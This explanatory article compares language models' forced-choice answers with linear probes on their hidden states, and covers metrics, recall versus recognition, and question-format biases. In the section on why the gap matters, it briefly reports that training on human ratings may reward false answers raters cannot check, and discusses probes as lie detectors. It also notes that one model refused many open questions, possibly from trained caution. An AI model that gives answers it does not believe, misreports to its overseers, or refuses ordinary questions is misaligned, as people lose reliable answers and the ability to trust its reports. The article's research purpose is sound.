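# Forced-choice generation as a test of whether a language model says what can be read from its activations

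## The two readings that the test compares

Forced-choice generation tests whether a language model's answers reflect information that the model has already computed. An experimenter asks the model a question with a fixed list of permitted answers, such as "Yes" and "No", and records which one it gives. For the same questions, the experimenter runs a simple classifier on the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally on the way to an answer. The classifier is sometimes right when the model's answer is wrong, and the experimenter measures how often this happens and tries to establish why.

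### From a prompt to an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up each token of the prompt in a table, replaces it with a long list of numbers, and then revises that list layer by layer. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, every layer adds two updates. An attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step processes each position separately. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) writes the rule as

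*h*ˡ = *h*ˡ⁻¹ + *a*ˡ + *f*ˡ

where *h*ˡ is the list at one token position after layer *l*, and *a*ˡ and *f*ˡ are the attention and feed-forward updates. The list *h*ˡ is a hidden state. OPT-6.7b, the Meta model that Azaria and Mitchell (2023) studied in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state. A 50-token prompt therefore leaves 1,600 hidden states to choose from, or about 6.5 million numbers.

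The last token position matters most for the answer because each position can draw only on itself and earlier ones, so only the last has access to the whole prompt, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out. From the final hidden state *h* at that position, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Each token *t* has its own list of weights *w*ₜ, and after a rescaling step its logit is the weighted sum *w*ₜ · *h*. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and the software either takes the most probable token or draws one at random according to those probabilities. Restricted decoding ignores every token not on the list of permitted answers. If only "Yes" and "No" are permitted and their logits are 7.2 and 5.9, the answer is "Yes", even if "Well" has a logit of 8.

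A linear probe is a second reading of the same computation. The experimenter picks a layer and a token position, records the hidden state there for a set of labelled items, and fits weights *θ* and a constant *b* so that

*p* = σ(*θ* · *h* + *b*)

comes out near 1 for true statements and near 0 for false ones. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The model itself stays fixed throughout. For questions with several options the procedure needs only a small change: *LUMOS* (2026) joins each option to the question, scores each combination with a classifier, and takes the highest.

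The probe and the forced answer are both weighted sums of a hidden state, but their weights come from different places. The model learns its weights for "Yes" and "No" during training, where they have to work for every use of those words, and they apply only to the last layer. The experimenter fits *θ* to one property and can apply it to whichever layer works best. This gives the probe an advantage that a fair comparison has to control for.

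### Decodable and expressed

A property is decodable if a specified probe can predict it from hidden states on items outside the probe's training set. It is expressed if one can predict it from the answer the model gives when asked. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, make the same distinction but call decodability "knowing". "Decodable" is safer because a probe's success does not show that the model uses the information.

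Neither term means much without a stated method of reading. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, argue that a claim of linear decodability is well defined only for a particular model, layer, property and dataset. Their best example is a small model trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes for telling "my" stones from "your" stones reached 99% accuracy. Experimenters had first tried to tell black stones from white ones, and those probes reached only 62 to 75%, which taken alone would suggest that the model does not represent the board linearly.

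The answer depends just as much on how the question is asked. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one. The accuracy of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of a probe on its hidden states rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. Correctly answered questions in the same place had a similar effect, so the drop may reflect an unfamiliar prompt rather than imitation of the errors. In either case, the test can only show that the model does not express something when asked in a particular way.

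A model's hidden states inevitably hold some information that its answers leave out. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed images to vision-language models and asked questions with one-word answers, such as whether the image contained a blue sphere. Probes on the hidden states recovered nearly everything about the scene, including the colours and materials of objects that the question never mentioned. A yes-or-no answer carries only one bit, so it cannot contain all of that. A gap between the probe's result and the answer is interesting only when the probe and the question are about the same property.

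### A worked example

In a hypothetical test, an experimenter uses 100 invented statements, 50 true and 50 false. A probe trained on other statements classifies 90 of the 100 correctly. The experimenter then asks the model about each one, "Is this statement true? Answer Yes or No", and the model answers "Yes" every time. The model is therefore right on 50 statements, the score expected from random guessing, and its accuracy is 40 percentage points below the probe's.

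Villuri and colleagues gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open-weight model, 1,200 candidate conclusions to check against a list of premises. Half of the conclusions followed from the premises, and the other half differed from a valid conclusion by a single edit that changed the meaning. The model answered "YES" to all 1,200. A linear probe on the model's hidden states classified 89.8% correctly when tested only on logical structures absent from the probe's training data.

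Accuracy depends on a cutoff, the score above which an item counts as true. With a bad cutoff, accuracy can be low even when the scores separate true items from false ones well. The usual remedy is AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen true item scores above a randomly chosen false one. Suppose the score is the "Yes" logit minus the "No" logit (the margin), so the model answers "Yes" whenever the score is above zero. Three true statements score 4.1, 3.6 and 2.9, and three false ones score 3.1, 2.2 and 1.5. All six scores are above zero, so the model answers "Yes" every time and its accuracy is 3 out of 6.

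AUC compares every true statement with every false one, which makes nine pairs. The true statement has the higher score in eight of them, and in the ninth it scores 2.9 against the false statement's 3.1. AUC is therefore 8/9, or about 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Moving the cutoff from 0 to 2.5 would raise accuracy to 5 out of 6 without changing any score. With only the six identical answers to compare, every pair is a tie, and since a tie counts as half, AUC drops to 0.5.

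An AUC of 0.89 therefore does not mean that 89% of the verdicts are right. Azaria and Mitchell used a classifier on the activations of OPT-6.7b's last layer to judge sentences that the model had written. Its AUC was 0.76, but its accuracy was only 62%. When they used 30% of the sentences to choose a new cutoff, accuracy on the rest was 71%.

### Four outcomes for each item

Totals hide which items the two readings disagree on. In the invented example, suppose the probe's ten errors fall evenly on true and false statements. The 100 items then divide like this:

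| | Answer right | Answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Probe right** | 45 | 45 |
| **Probe wrong** | 5 | 5 |

When both readings are right, this suggests that the information is in the hidden states and reaches the answer, but the evidence can be weak. As the example shows, a model that always answers "Yes" is right about every true statement, whatever it has computed.

The reason for running the test is the 45 items where the probe was right and the model's answer was wrong. The more obvious reading is that the model had the information it needed but its answer did not reflect it. The other is that the probe picked up on something else, such as a word that is common in false statements.

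When the probe is wrong and the model's answer is right, this suggests that the probe missed information the model used, perhaps because it is in another layer or in a form that no weighted sum can capture, but the result can also be luck. When both are wrong, the information may be absent or the label may be wrong. For example, Azaria and Mitchell concede that the sentence "Lima gets an average of 1 hour of sunshine per day", which the human judges in their study marked as false, is true in winter.

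Real counts are usually less extreme. The 4-billion-parameter model that Villuri and colleagues tested got 82 of the 1,200 conclusions wrong, and the probe was right on 52 of those (63.4%). Random guessing would have been right on about 41. The probe's overall accuracy was 95.0% and the model's was 93.2%, so there were also about 30 items that the model got right and the probe got wrong. The probe's net advantage of 22 items therefore comes from about 82 disagreements, with the probe right in 52 and the model right in about 30. Reporting only the 52 exaggerates how much the model's answers leave out.

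### Where the idea came from

The idea developed between 2022 and 2024. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had models from the AI company Anthropic propose an answer and then judge it by choosing between "(A) True" and "(B) False", an early forced choice. They also trained an extra output to predict whether a model could answer a question, but they retrained the whole model along with it, so this was not a probe of a fixed model. Later that year, Burns and colleagues looked for truth in hidden states without labels, using the constraint that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. Averaged over five models and ten datasets, their method reached 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers (corrected for any lean towards one option) and 83.7% for an ordinary probe trained with labels. Azaria and Mitchell trained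 a small non-linear classifier on statements about five topics and tested it on a sixth. With OPT-6.7b, it averaged 71% at the best layer, while prompting the model with a few labelled examples gave 54%. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) reported a 40-point difference between probe accuracy and the accuracy of written answers for LLaMA-7B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) sampled 30 answers to each question and used a probe to pick one. This raised accuracy by 30 to 40 points on some kinds of error, including questions that the model usually got wrong but sometimes got right.

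These numbers are not comparable with one another, and some of them compare measurements that are not quite equivalent. In Li and colleagues' work, the probe judged ready-made pairs of question and answer, whereas the model had to write its own answer. Recognising a good answer is generally easier than producing one, so part of the 40-point gap may come from the difference between the tasks. A forced choice removes that difference by having the model make the same judgement as the probe.

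Later work has also cast doubt on whether the probes detect truthfulness. Orgad and colleagues themselves reported that a probe trained on one task rarely outperformed a method using only logits on a different task. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) retested Azaria and Mitchell's classifier on altered versions of statements and concluded that representations of truthfulness rely on superficial resemblance. According to *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge rather than whether its output is true.

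### Why the gap matters, and who can measure it

Most evaluation of language models consists of asking questions and grading the answers. If a model can answer wrongly even when its activations contain the right information, a low score is poor evidence that it lacks a capability. Qwen3-0.6B seemed unable to check a logical conclusion, but adding four worked examples to the prompt raised its score from 50% to 81%. An evaluator who saw only the first score would have underestimated what a user could get from the model with very little effort.

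The other worry is honesty. Burns and colleagues pointed out that training a model to produce answers that people rate highly can reward false answers that the raters can't check. In that case more questions of the same kind may not help, and a reading that bypasses the answer would be valuable. They did not test their method on models that were actively deceiving anyone, though, so its use as a lie detector was still a hope. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which separates honesty from accuracy, addresses the same problem through behaviour, by looking for a "belief" that stays consistent across related questions. It acknowledges that people still dispute whether language models have beliefs at all. A probe does not settle that dispute, but it can show that a distinction between true and false is present in the activations, which is a weaker claim and much easier to check.

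Anyone with access to a model can ask it a question, but reading its hidden states requires running the model on one's own machines or having the owner's cooperation, so Orgad and colleagues describe their approach as restricted to open-source models. Companies that keep their weights private can run the test on their own systems. Outsiders get the text of the answer and sometimes a few logits. Many interfaces to leading models expose the top 20, according to Fedzechkina and colleagues. That can be enough to see how close "No" came to "Yes", but not to train a probe on the hidden states. Public evidence therefore relies heavily on small open-weight models. The largest that Villuri and colleagues tested had 8 billion parameters.

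## Why force a choice instead of asking an open question

A forced choice gives the model the same task as the probe, though that task is easier than answering an open question. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) tests small open-weight models on open questions such as "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus and the reference answer is Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. A model that answers "BMW" may lack the information, or it may have it and fail to produce the name. If it answers "Volvo", someone has to decide whether that counts as correct. If it says it isn't sure, there is no answer to mark. A choice between "Volvo Buses" and "BMW" removes these difficulties but creates others, since a model that picks at random is right half the time.

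### What else an open question tests

Marking errors alone can create a gap between what a probe reads from a model's activations and what the model says. Experimenters usually count an answer as right only if it matches the reference word for word. When Gekhman and colleagues checked this method against human labels, it accepted only 19% to 40% of the right answers, depending on the type of question. They used a second language model as the judge instead, and it accepted nearly all the right answers, though about 9% of the answers it accepted on questions about manufacturers were wrong. An experimenter who compared a probe with answers marked by exact matching could find a large gap made up mostly of marking errors.

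Refusals are just as hard to interpret. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, asked OpenAI and Google models about stock-market closing prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest of the OpenAI models, refused most open questions on the topics with less coverage. It may have lacked the information, or its training may have made it cautious. None of the models refused to judge whether a stated result was correct.

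Better grading can solve part of this problem without a forced choice. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) recommends asking the question without options and having a language model compare the free-form answer with a reference, arguing that multiple-choice results agree poorly with human grading. This helps when the wording of an answer is disputed, but not when the model can't produce the name at all.

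### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

Gekhman and colleagues found a way to measure the probe and the model's output on one scale. For each question they collect several right and wrong answers, give every answer a score, and look at all pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Their measure of knowledge, *K*, is

*K* = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) ÷ (all pairs)

External scores come from the model's output probabilities, and the internal score comes from a linear probe on its hidden state after the question and answer. There are three external scores. The first is the probability that the model would write the answer, which is the product of the answer's token probabilities. The second adjusts that probability for length. The third uses a forced choice, in which the model sees the question with a proposed answer and must reply "A" for correct or "B" for incorrect.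 This third score is the probability of "A" divided by the combined probability of "A" and "B".

For the Volvo question, Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, gave these scores:

| Candidate | Probability of writing it | Forced choice, probability of "correct" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW (wrong) | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
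| BMW Group (wrong) | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines (wrong) | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis (wrong) | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| ***K*** | **3/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

Two right answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs. When the answers are ranked by the model's probability of writing them, "Volvo" is above every wrong answer except "BMW", and "Volvo Buses" is last, so *K* is 3/8. Adjusting for length lowers it to 2/8. In the forced choice, "Volvo Buses" beats three wrong answers and ties with "BMW Group", while "Volvo" beats two. *K* gives no credit for ties, unlike AUC, so it is 5/8. The probe orders all eight pairs correctly. Its scores are all below 0.5, but this doesn't affect *K*, just as it wouldn't affect AUC.

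*K* also compares answers to the same question, whereas AUC usually pools items from a whole dataset. A probe can do well on pooled items just by detecting which questions are easy. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) gives a reason to worry about this. Classifiers that predicted whether a model would answer correctly worked about as well with another model's hidden states as with the model's own. On factual questions, the model's own states had an advantage of about 5% once the comparison was limited to items on which the models disagreed. Detecting easy questions doesn't raise *K*, because every candidate answers the same question.

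The full experiment covered about 1,700 questions for each of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The questions asked who someone's spouse was, who wrote a book, which label represented a musician and which company made a product. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the reference answer if it had not come up. They trained the probe on 2,000 other questions, chosen so that their facts would not help with the test questions. *K* was higher for the probe than for any external score in all 12 combinations of model and question type. The average gap was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama-3-8B to 48% for Mistral-7B and 57% for Gemma. These gaps are relative, so a rise in *K* from 0.50 to 0.70 would be a 40% gap. In a smaller experiment with Qwen3-32B, the gap was 12.5%.

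The gap is measured against the best external score, which was the forced choice in every setting. So the 40% gap remains even when the model doesn't have to produce the name itself. Measuring against the probability of writing the answer would have given a larger gap, especially for Llama. A forced choice recovers some of what open answers leave out, but not all of it in these models.

For 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 sampled answers was right. In some of these cases, amounting to 9% of all questions, the probe still scored the reference answer above every wrong candidate. The figure falls to 7.2% if we also require that the model give the reference answer a probability below 1%. Some of these cases must be luck, since a random score would rank the right answer above ten wrong ones one time in eleven. The probe was also far from reliable. When Gekhman and colleagues used it to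 choose among all the candidates, with the reference answer always included, its top choice was right on 32.0% of questions, compared with 21.2% for the model's own most probable answer, generated token by token.

According to *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), reinforcement learning can teach a model to reliably recall a fact it had recalled only rarely, by rewarding the occasional right answer. If 1,000 attempts yield no right answer, this method has very little to reinforce, and asking the model to choose may be the only practical way to get the fact out of it.

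### Recall and recognition

Psychologists distinguish recalling a name from recognising it on a list, and language models show a similar difference. The best-controlled evidence comes from Davidson and colleagues, who trained eight open-weight models on 150 invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease. During training, they asked the models both "What is the cure?" and whether a named drug was the cure. The models learned to recognise the facts first, and for a while they judged candidate answers well above chance but produced almost no right answers themselves. When training moved on to unrelated facts, recall collapsed, while recognition declined slowly and levelled off at a higher accuracy.

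Recognizing a fact may take less than fully knowing it, though. A loose link between the drug and the disease could be enough to tell a familiar pairing from an unfamiliar one. Results from Davidson and colleagues suggest this. After they changed the facts by training models on new answers, the models wrote the new answer when asked an open question, but accepted both the old and new answers as correct. Saying "yes" to a right answer is weak evidence that a model knows the fact unless it also says "no" to plausible wrong ones.

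*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same difference in 13 models, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when given the original passage up to that point, and as recalled if the model could answer questions about it without the passage. GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, since replaced by newer models, encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall about a quarter to a third of them without intermediate reasoning. Part of this difference comes from the definitions, because a model had to succeed on only one of two tasks for a fact to count as encoded, but had to answer all four questions correctly, two in each direction, for it to count as recalled.

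Reversed questions give a cleaner comparison. If a text says that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, a direct question asks for the club and a reversed one asks for the band. On facts it had encoded, GPT-5 answered 82.9% of the direct questions and 74% of the reversed ones. When given four options, none of the 13 models did noticeably worse on reversed questions, and nine did better. The difficulty therefore lies mainly in producing the answer. Calderon and colleagues suggest that the hidden knowledge that probes detect may also be hard for models to produce, and that the right prompt might bring it out.

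The gap between a probe's accuracy and the model's accuracy on open questions combines two kinds of failure. Sometimes the model can't recall the name but would pick it from a list. Other times it would pick the wrong name even if the list included the right one. A forced choice leaves only the second kind, which difficulty in recalling a name can't explain.

### Picking from a list and free association

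*From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) compared both formats with hidden states, using word meanings instead of facts. It tested eight open-weight models on 5,000 common English nouns. In the forced choice, the prompt gave a cue word and 16 candidates, and the model had to pick the two most closely related to the cue. Each cue had 313 lists of candidates, which together included every other noun exactly once. In free association, the prompt gave only the cue, and the model wrote five associated words in each of 126 runs. Each method therefore called for about 630 responses per cue.

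They counted how often each cue led to each response, giving less weight to responses that were common across cues. Two nouns counted as similar if they led to similar responses. They also recorded each noun's hidden state at each layer and measured how closely the hidden states of two nouns pointed in the same direction (their cosine similarity). They then correlated the behavioural and hidden-state similarities across 500,000 pairs of nouns, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relationship.

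The correlation with the models' hidden states averaged 0.43 for forced choice and 0.18 for free association. FastText, a ready-made set of word vectors unrelated to the eight models, reached 0.20, so free association predicted a model's hidden states no better than a general-purpose resource did. Forced choice also agreed better on close neighbours. Of the 200 nouns nearest to a given noun in the hidden states, 29% were also among the 200 nearest according to the forced choices. For free association, the overlap was highest among the five nearest nouns, at 18%.

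Much of the structure that forced choice recovers is common to many models. Word similarities from the hidden states of the other seven models correlated at 0.74 with those of the model under test. Together with two sets of word vectors, they explained 56.9% of the variation in that model's similarities for held-out words. Adding the forced choices raised this by 2.2 percentage points, and adding free association raised it by 0.2. Forced choice therefore adds some information specific to the model, but not much beyond what the other models provide.

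Schiekiera and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of data each task produces. A fixed list makes every cue comparable with every other, whereas free responses are spread over thousands of words, so two cues may have few in common. That seems right but incomplete, because the instructions also differ. Picking the most closely related words is close to what cosine similarity measures. Giving the first words that come to mind for "dog" may produce "leash", which is associated with dogs but not similar to them. Some of the advantage of forced choice may therefore come from the instruction and not from the list.

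The choice wasn't fully forced. On average, only 85.3% of first responses followed the rules, and the rate for one model was 62.3%. Repeated prompting raised the average to 96.2%. Restricted decoding would have prevented responses that broke the rules.

### Guessing, hints and the missing "don't know"

A model choosing from a list can be right without any relevant information. On 100 yes-or-no questions with equal numbers of each answer, a model that guesses gets 50 right on average, and 60 or more about 3% of the time. With four options, the average drops to 25. If one answer is correct more often than the others, always giving it scores higher than guessing evenly. For example, when 90% of the proposed answers are right, always replying "yes" scores 90%. Davidson and colleagues therefore subtract the score of the best constant answer before they call a model a useful judge of facts.

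Guessing can widen the gap between a model's scores for recalling facts and for judging statements. Averaged over three kinds of public record, GPT-5.4 recalled 45% of the facts and judged 73% of the statements correctly, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 65% and 83%. The raw gaps are 28 and 18 points. If a model recognises a share *k* of the facts and guesses evenly on the rest, it will score *k* + (1 − *k*)/2, so *k* is twice the score minus 1. That gives 46% for GPT-5.4 and 66% for Gemini, each one point above recall. On this simple assumption, guessing accounts for nearly all of both average gaps. GPT-5.4 Nano had the largest raw gap, 39 points, only because it recalled nothing and judged 39% of statements correctly, which is below the 50% expected from guessing.

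The averages hide real differences between recall and recognition. On basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 recalled 50% of the scores, accepted 80% of the correct scores and rejected 88% of the incorrect ones. After the same correction, recognition is 68%, 18 points above recall.

Asking a question several times helps against random guessing, but not against a steady preference. Calderon and colleagues asked each multiple-choice question eight times with the options in a different order, and a model that guessed at random each time would get more than half right in only about 3% of cases. But a model that always picks the most famous name on the list will be right all eight times whenever that name is the answer.

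Options can also reveal the answer. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* reports that models can often answer questions from popular benchmarks without seeing the question. *BenchMarker* (2026) found that accuracy is much higher on items that models can answer from the options alone. Some of those items may be easy, but a high score on them is poor evidence that the model used the question. An experimenter can check whether the model still beats chance when shown only the options. The extent of the problem depends on the format, which is covered in "Writing the question and its answer options".

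Finally, a choice between two answers doesn't let a model express indecision. *Mind the Gap* (2026) asked 24 models about their preferences and allowed them to reply "Equal Preference" or "Depends". Depending on the model, they did so in 48.2% to 100% of cases. A forced choice would have recorded a preference every time. Factual questions, unlike preferences, have a right answer, but a model with no relevant information will still pick one of the two options, and its answer will look the same as one based on knowledge. The probe can't answer "don't know" either, so the comparison is fair in this respect.

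### What each kind of answer supports

A correct answer to an open question is strong evidence that the model knows the answer, since few models would guess "Volvo Buses" by chance. But a wrong answer is weak evidence of ignorance, because the model may have failed to recall what it knows, answered too cautiously, or been marked incorrectly. Open questions are also the only way to get an answer the experimenter didn't think to list, an advantage that *Too Open for Opinion?* (2025) emphasises for simulated opinion surveys.

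One correct forced choice means little, but a score clearly above chance, on items where the options don't give away the answer, shows that the information can affect the model's answer. It doesn't show that the model would produce the information without being shown the options. Gemma rated "Volvo Buses" above "BMW" when asked to judge each, but never wrote "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts. The open question is therefore better for predicting what users will see. A wrong forced choice can't be explained by trouble recalling the name or grading the answer, but it may still come from the wording of the question or a bias towards one option.

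Asking each item as both an open question and a forced choice can therefore help explain a failure. If the model fails only the open question, it probably had trouble recalling the answer or avoided committing to one. If it fails both while a probe reads the right answer from its hidden states, better recall won't fix the failure, and the experimenter has to look for the cause between the hidden states and the choice.

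## Writing the question and its answer options

The wording of a question can create a gap between a model's answer and a probe's, so it is the first thing to check when the two disagree. *DelegationBench* (2026), a test of when AI agents should ask before acting, put the same 48 questions to ten models in five equivalent formats. The rate at which a model chose to act varied between formats by up to 4.2 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.8 and up to 52.5 for GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model. The format with the largest effect also differed between models. An experimenter therefore can't assume that any format is safe and has to run the checks on the model under test.

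### Stating the property

A probe learns a property from labelled examples, without a definition, but the model has only the wording of the question to go on. If the model interprets that wording differently from the person who labelled the examples, the probe and the model's answer are about different properties.

Even a familiar word in a question, such as "grammatical", gives the model something extra to interpret. An experimenter can test a model's grammar by asking whether a sentence is grammatical, or by checking whether the model gives it a higher probability than a nearly identical ungrammatical sentence. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) found that asking gave worse results than reading the probabilities. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) argues that such extra demands especially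 hurt the performance of small models, and most public evidence on probes comes from small models.

Fuller definitions of the answer options usually help. In *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, He, Brandt and colleagues (2026) had four open-weight models sort the actions in political news reports into 15 categories. With only the category names, the models averaged 0.457 on macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that weights every category equally. Short definitions raised the average to 0.574, and adding examples and rules for borderline cases raised it to 0.633. But reversing only the order of the category entries changed 21.2% of the answers on a sample of 312 reports.

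A model can also ignore the definition and go by the label. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, tested this by moving each definition to a different label, so that the definition of a march could be paired with the label "rally". On news reports of protests, Mistral-7B followed the new definitions 10.8% of the time and gave the original label 55.8% of the time. An experimenter who uses "deceptive" in a narrow technical sense may therefore get answers about deception in the everyday sense. A probe trained on the technical labels would then outperform those answers simply because the two use different definitions. Arbitrary labels avoid the everyday meaning, though they can lead a model to invert its answers.

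Some questions combine several judgements. *Describe, Don't Decide* (Wu and Latecki, 2026) tested eight vision-language models on whether two things in a picture had the same colour or material. When the models described each thing separately, comparing the descriptions gave the right answer in 66.3% of the cases where the direct answer had been wrong. Showing the models enlarged crops of the two things raised accuracy by only 1.1 points, so they had not simply failed to make out the image. Asking about the parts separately is an easy way to find out whether a model fails at the individual judgements or at combining them.

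Negative questions are best avoided. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, asked 29 models whether conclusions followed from sentences with words such as "probably" and "must". Accuracy was 52.3% when the question began "Is it incorrect" or "Is it invalid", and 33.6% when it began "Is it not correct" or "Is it not valid". Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy fell from 78.1% to 20.8%. The scoring took "Yes" to "Is it not correct" to mean that the conclusion was not correct, but in ordinary English it can equally mean that the conclusion was correct.

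Some of these errors may therefore be misreadings by the scorer. In *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, Huang, Lu and Cai (2026) put moral questions about short stories to eight current models in six languages and compared the first word of each reply with the sentence it opened. The two disagreed in 3.3% of replies to plain questions and 31.3% of replies to negative ones, such as "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?" *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) criticizes earlier tests on the same ground, because they added phrases like "don't you agree". An experimenter who can't avoid a negative question should let the model write full sentences for a sample of items and check what its "Yes" means.

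### Yes or No, named options, or letters

The same judgement can be posed as "Is this statement true? Answer Yes or No", as "Is this statement true or false?" or as a choice between "A. True" and "B. False", and each format is prone to different errors.

With Yes and No, the usual trouble is a lean towards one word. The check is to ask each question again with the opposite term. Suppose *q*₁ is the share of replies that call an act wrong when the question is "Was it wrong?", and *q*₂ is the share that call it wrong when the question is "Was it right?". Huang and colleagues separate the judgement from the lean like this:

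judgement = (*q*₁ + *q*₂) ÷ 2

lean towards "Yes" = (*q*₁ − *q*₂) ÷ 2

If a model calls an act wrong in 60% of replies to the first question and 80% of replies to the second, its judgement is 70% "wrong" and its lean is 10 points towards "No". On plain questions, all eight models leaned towards "No" in all six languages, by 11 points on average. Of the models that Wu and Latecki tested, five leaned towards "different" and three towards "same". When asked whether two things were the same and then whether they were different, these models contradicted themselves on 31.4% of the questions.

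Scoring named options by the probability of their text can favor the wrong one. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) gave the example of a person who wants to submerge himself in water and must choose between a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. A language model spreads its probability over every possible string, so "bathtub", which isn't on the list, takes probability from "whirlpool bath", and "puddle" can score highest. They corrected for this by dividing each option's probability by its probability after a neutral phrase such as "the answer is:". On a set of common-sense questions, this raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy from 61.0% to 66.7%.

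Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out when competition between wordings can matter at all. If *P* is the total probability of the listed options, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the probabilities of the top two, competition cannot change the answer when

1 − *P* < *p*₁ − *p*₂

If "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35, only 0.10 is left for all other strings. Giving all of it to "puddle" would raise it to 0.45, so "whirlpool bath" would still win. When the prompt listed the options and included two worked examples, the leftover probability was too small to change the winner for at least 95% of questions in models trained to follow instructions. The problem is therefore mostly historical for a forced choice that shows its options, but checking that the leftover probability is smaller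 than the gap between the top two options takes one line of code. Passing this check doesn't show that the answer is right, and listing the options lowered accuracy for some older models without instruction training.

Having the model answer with a letter removes the competition between wordings but introduces a preference for particular letters. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) separated this from a preference for the first or last position. GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy varied by the letter of the right answer, with a standard deviation of 5.5 points. The standard deviation was 5.1 when the letters were shuffled, so that "B" might label the first option, and 1.0 when they were removed. The letters were therefore the main cause of the variation in that model, although some other models still had a marked preference for certain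 positions without letters. Removing the letters usually lowered accuracy, so it isn't a general remedy.

### Option order

An experimenter can test for an order effect by moving the right answer through every position and comparing the scores. When Zheng and colleagues did this with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, LLaMA-30B scored 68.2% with every right answer at A and 41.2% with every right answer at D. On the unaltered exam it scored 53.1%, about 14 points below GPT-3.5 Turbo, so moving every right answer to A raised its score above GPT-3.5 Turbo's unaltered score.

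Newer models are less sensitive to the position of the correct answer, but position still affects them. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the test with direct answers and found a difference between the best and worst positions of 15.3 points for Qwen3-1.7B, 8.1 for DeepSeek-V4 and 3.6 for GPT-5.2. Their conclusion that larger models have less of this bias holds at the extremes of size, but the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model varied by 12.1 points and the 8-billion-parameter one by only 6.6. When asked to reason step by step, all eight models varied by about 5 points or less in English, though the difference did not shrink for DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.2, which had varied least with direct answers. The figures for direct answers are the relevant ones here because a forced choice compared with a probe usually asks for an immediate answer.

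With two options, running each item in both orders is enough to estimate the preference and remove it. Let *m*₁ be the logit of "A" minus the logit of "B" when "True" is option A, and let *m*₂ be the same difference when "True" is option B. If the preference for "A" adds the same amount both times, then

preference for "True" = (*m*₁ − *m*₂) ÷ 2

preference for "A" = (*m*₁ + *m*₂) ÷ 2

If the margins are 2.0 and 0.6, the first formula gives 0.7 in favour of "True" and the second gives 1.3 in favour of "A". Because the preference for "A" is larger, the model picks "A" in both orders and seems to have no view.

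Reversing the options doesn't remove a model's bias towards the option containing the word used in the question. Huang and colleagues found that models favoured that option by 8 points on average, compared with 5 for the option listed second. If the question is "Was it wrong?", the word "wrong" is in the question whichever option comes first. Swapping the term in the question is a separate check from swapping the options, and combining the two gives four versions of each item.

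### Worked examples

Worked examples show a model what kind of answer is wanted, but they can also bias which answer it gives. In *Calibrate Before Use* (2021), Zhao, Wallace and colleagues gave a small GPT-3 model four film-review snippets labelled positive or negative and asked it to label another. Reordering the four examples could raise accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%. When three positive examples came first and a negative one last, the model labelled nearly 90% of new snippets negative. To check for this bias, they replaced the snippet to be labelled with "N/A". An unbiased model should then give "positive" a probability of 50%, but with one of their prompts it gave 61.8%.

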